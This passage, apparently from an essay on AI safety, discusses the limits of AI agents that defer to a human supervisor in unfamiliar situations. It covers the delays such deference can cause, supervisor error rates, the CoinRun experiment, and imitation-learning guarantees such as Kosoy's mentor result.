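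Waiting for an answer may be dangerous, for example when the agent is driving a car. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* suggested that many AI systems might meet the same unfamiliar situation and all stop at once. There might then be too few people to answer them, when people most needed the systems.

The helper may not know the answer either. Suppose a supervisor is right in 95% of familiar cases but only 60% of unfamiliar ones, and the agent asks only about unfamiliar cases. If the agent would have been right half the time alone, asking still helps, but much less than its designers would expect from testing the supervisor on familiar cases. The CoinRun experiment couldn't reveal this problem because its expert had trained on the kind of level in which the agent needed help.

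A wrong answer can also affect later decisions. The learner that imitates a demonstrator gives more weight to models that predict the demonstrator's mistakes, and it is only guaranteed not to do much worse than the demonstrator. Plaut and colleagues describe a result by Kosoy in which an agent can eventually do better than its mentor. The result requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, so it doesn't help when the supervisor can't tell which actions are safe.
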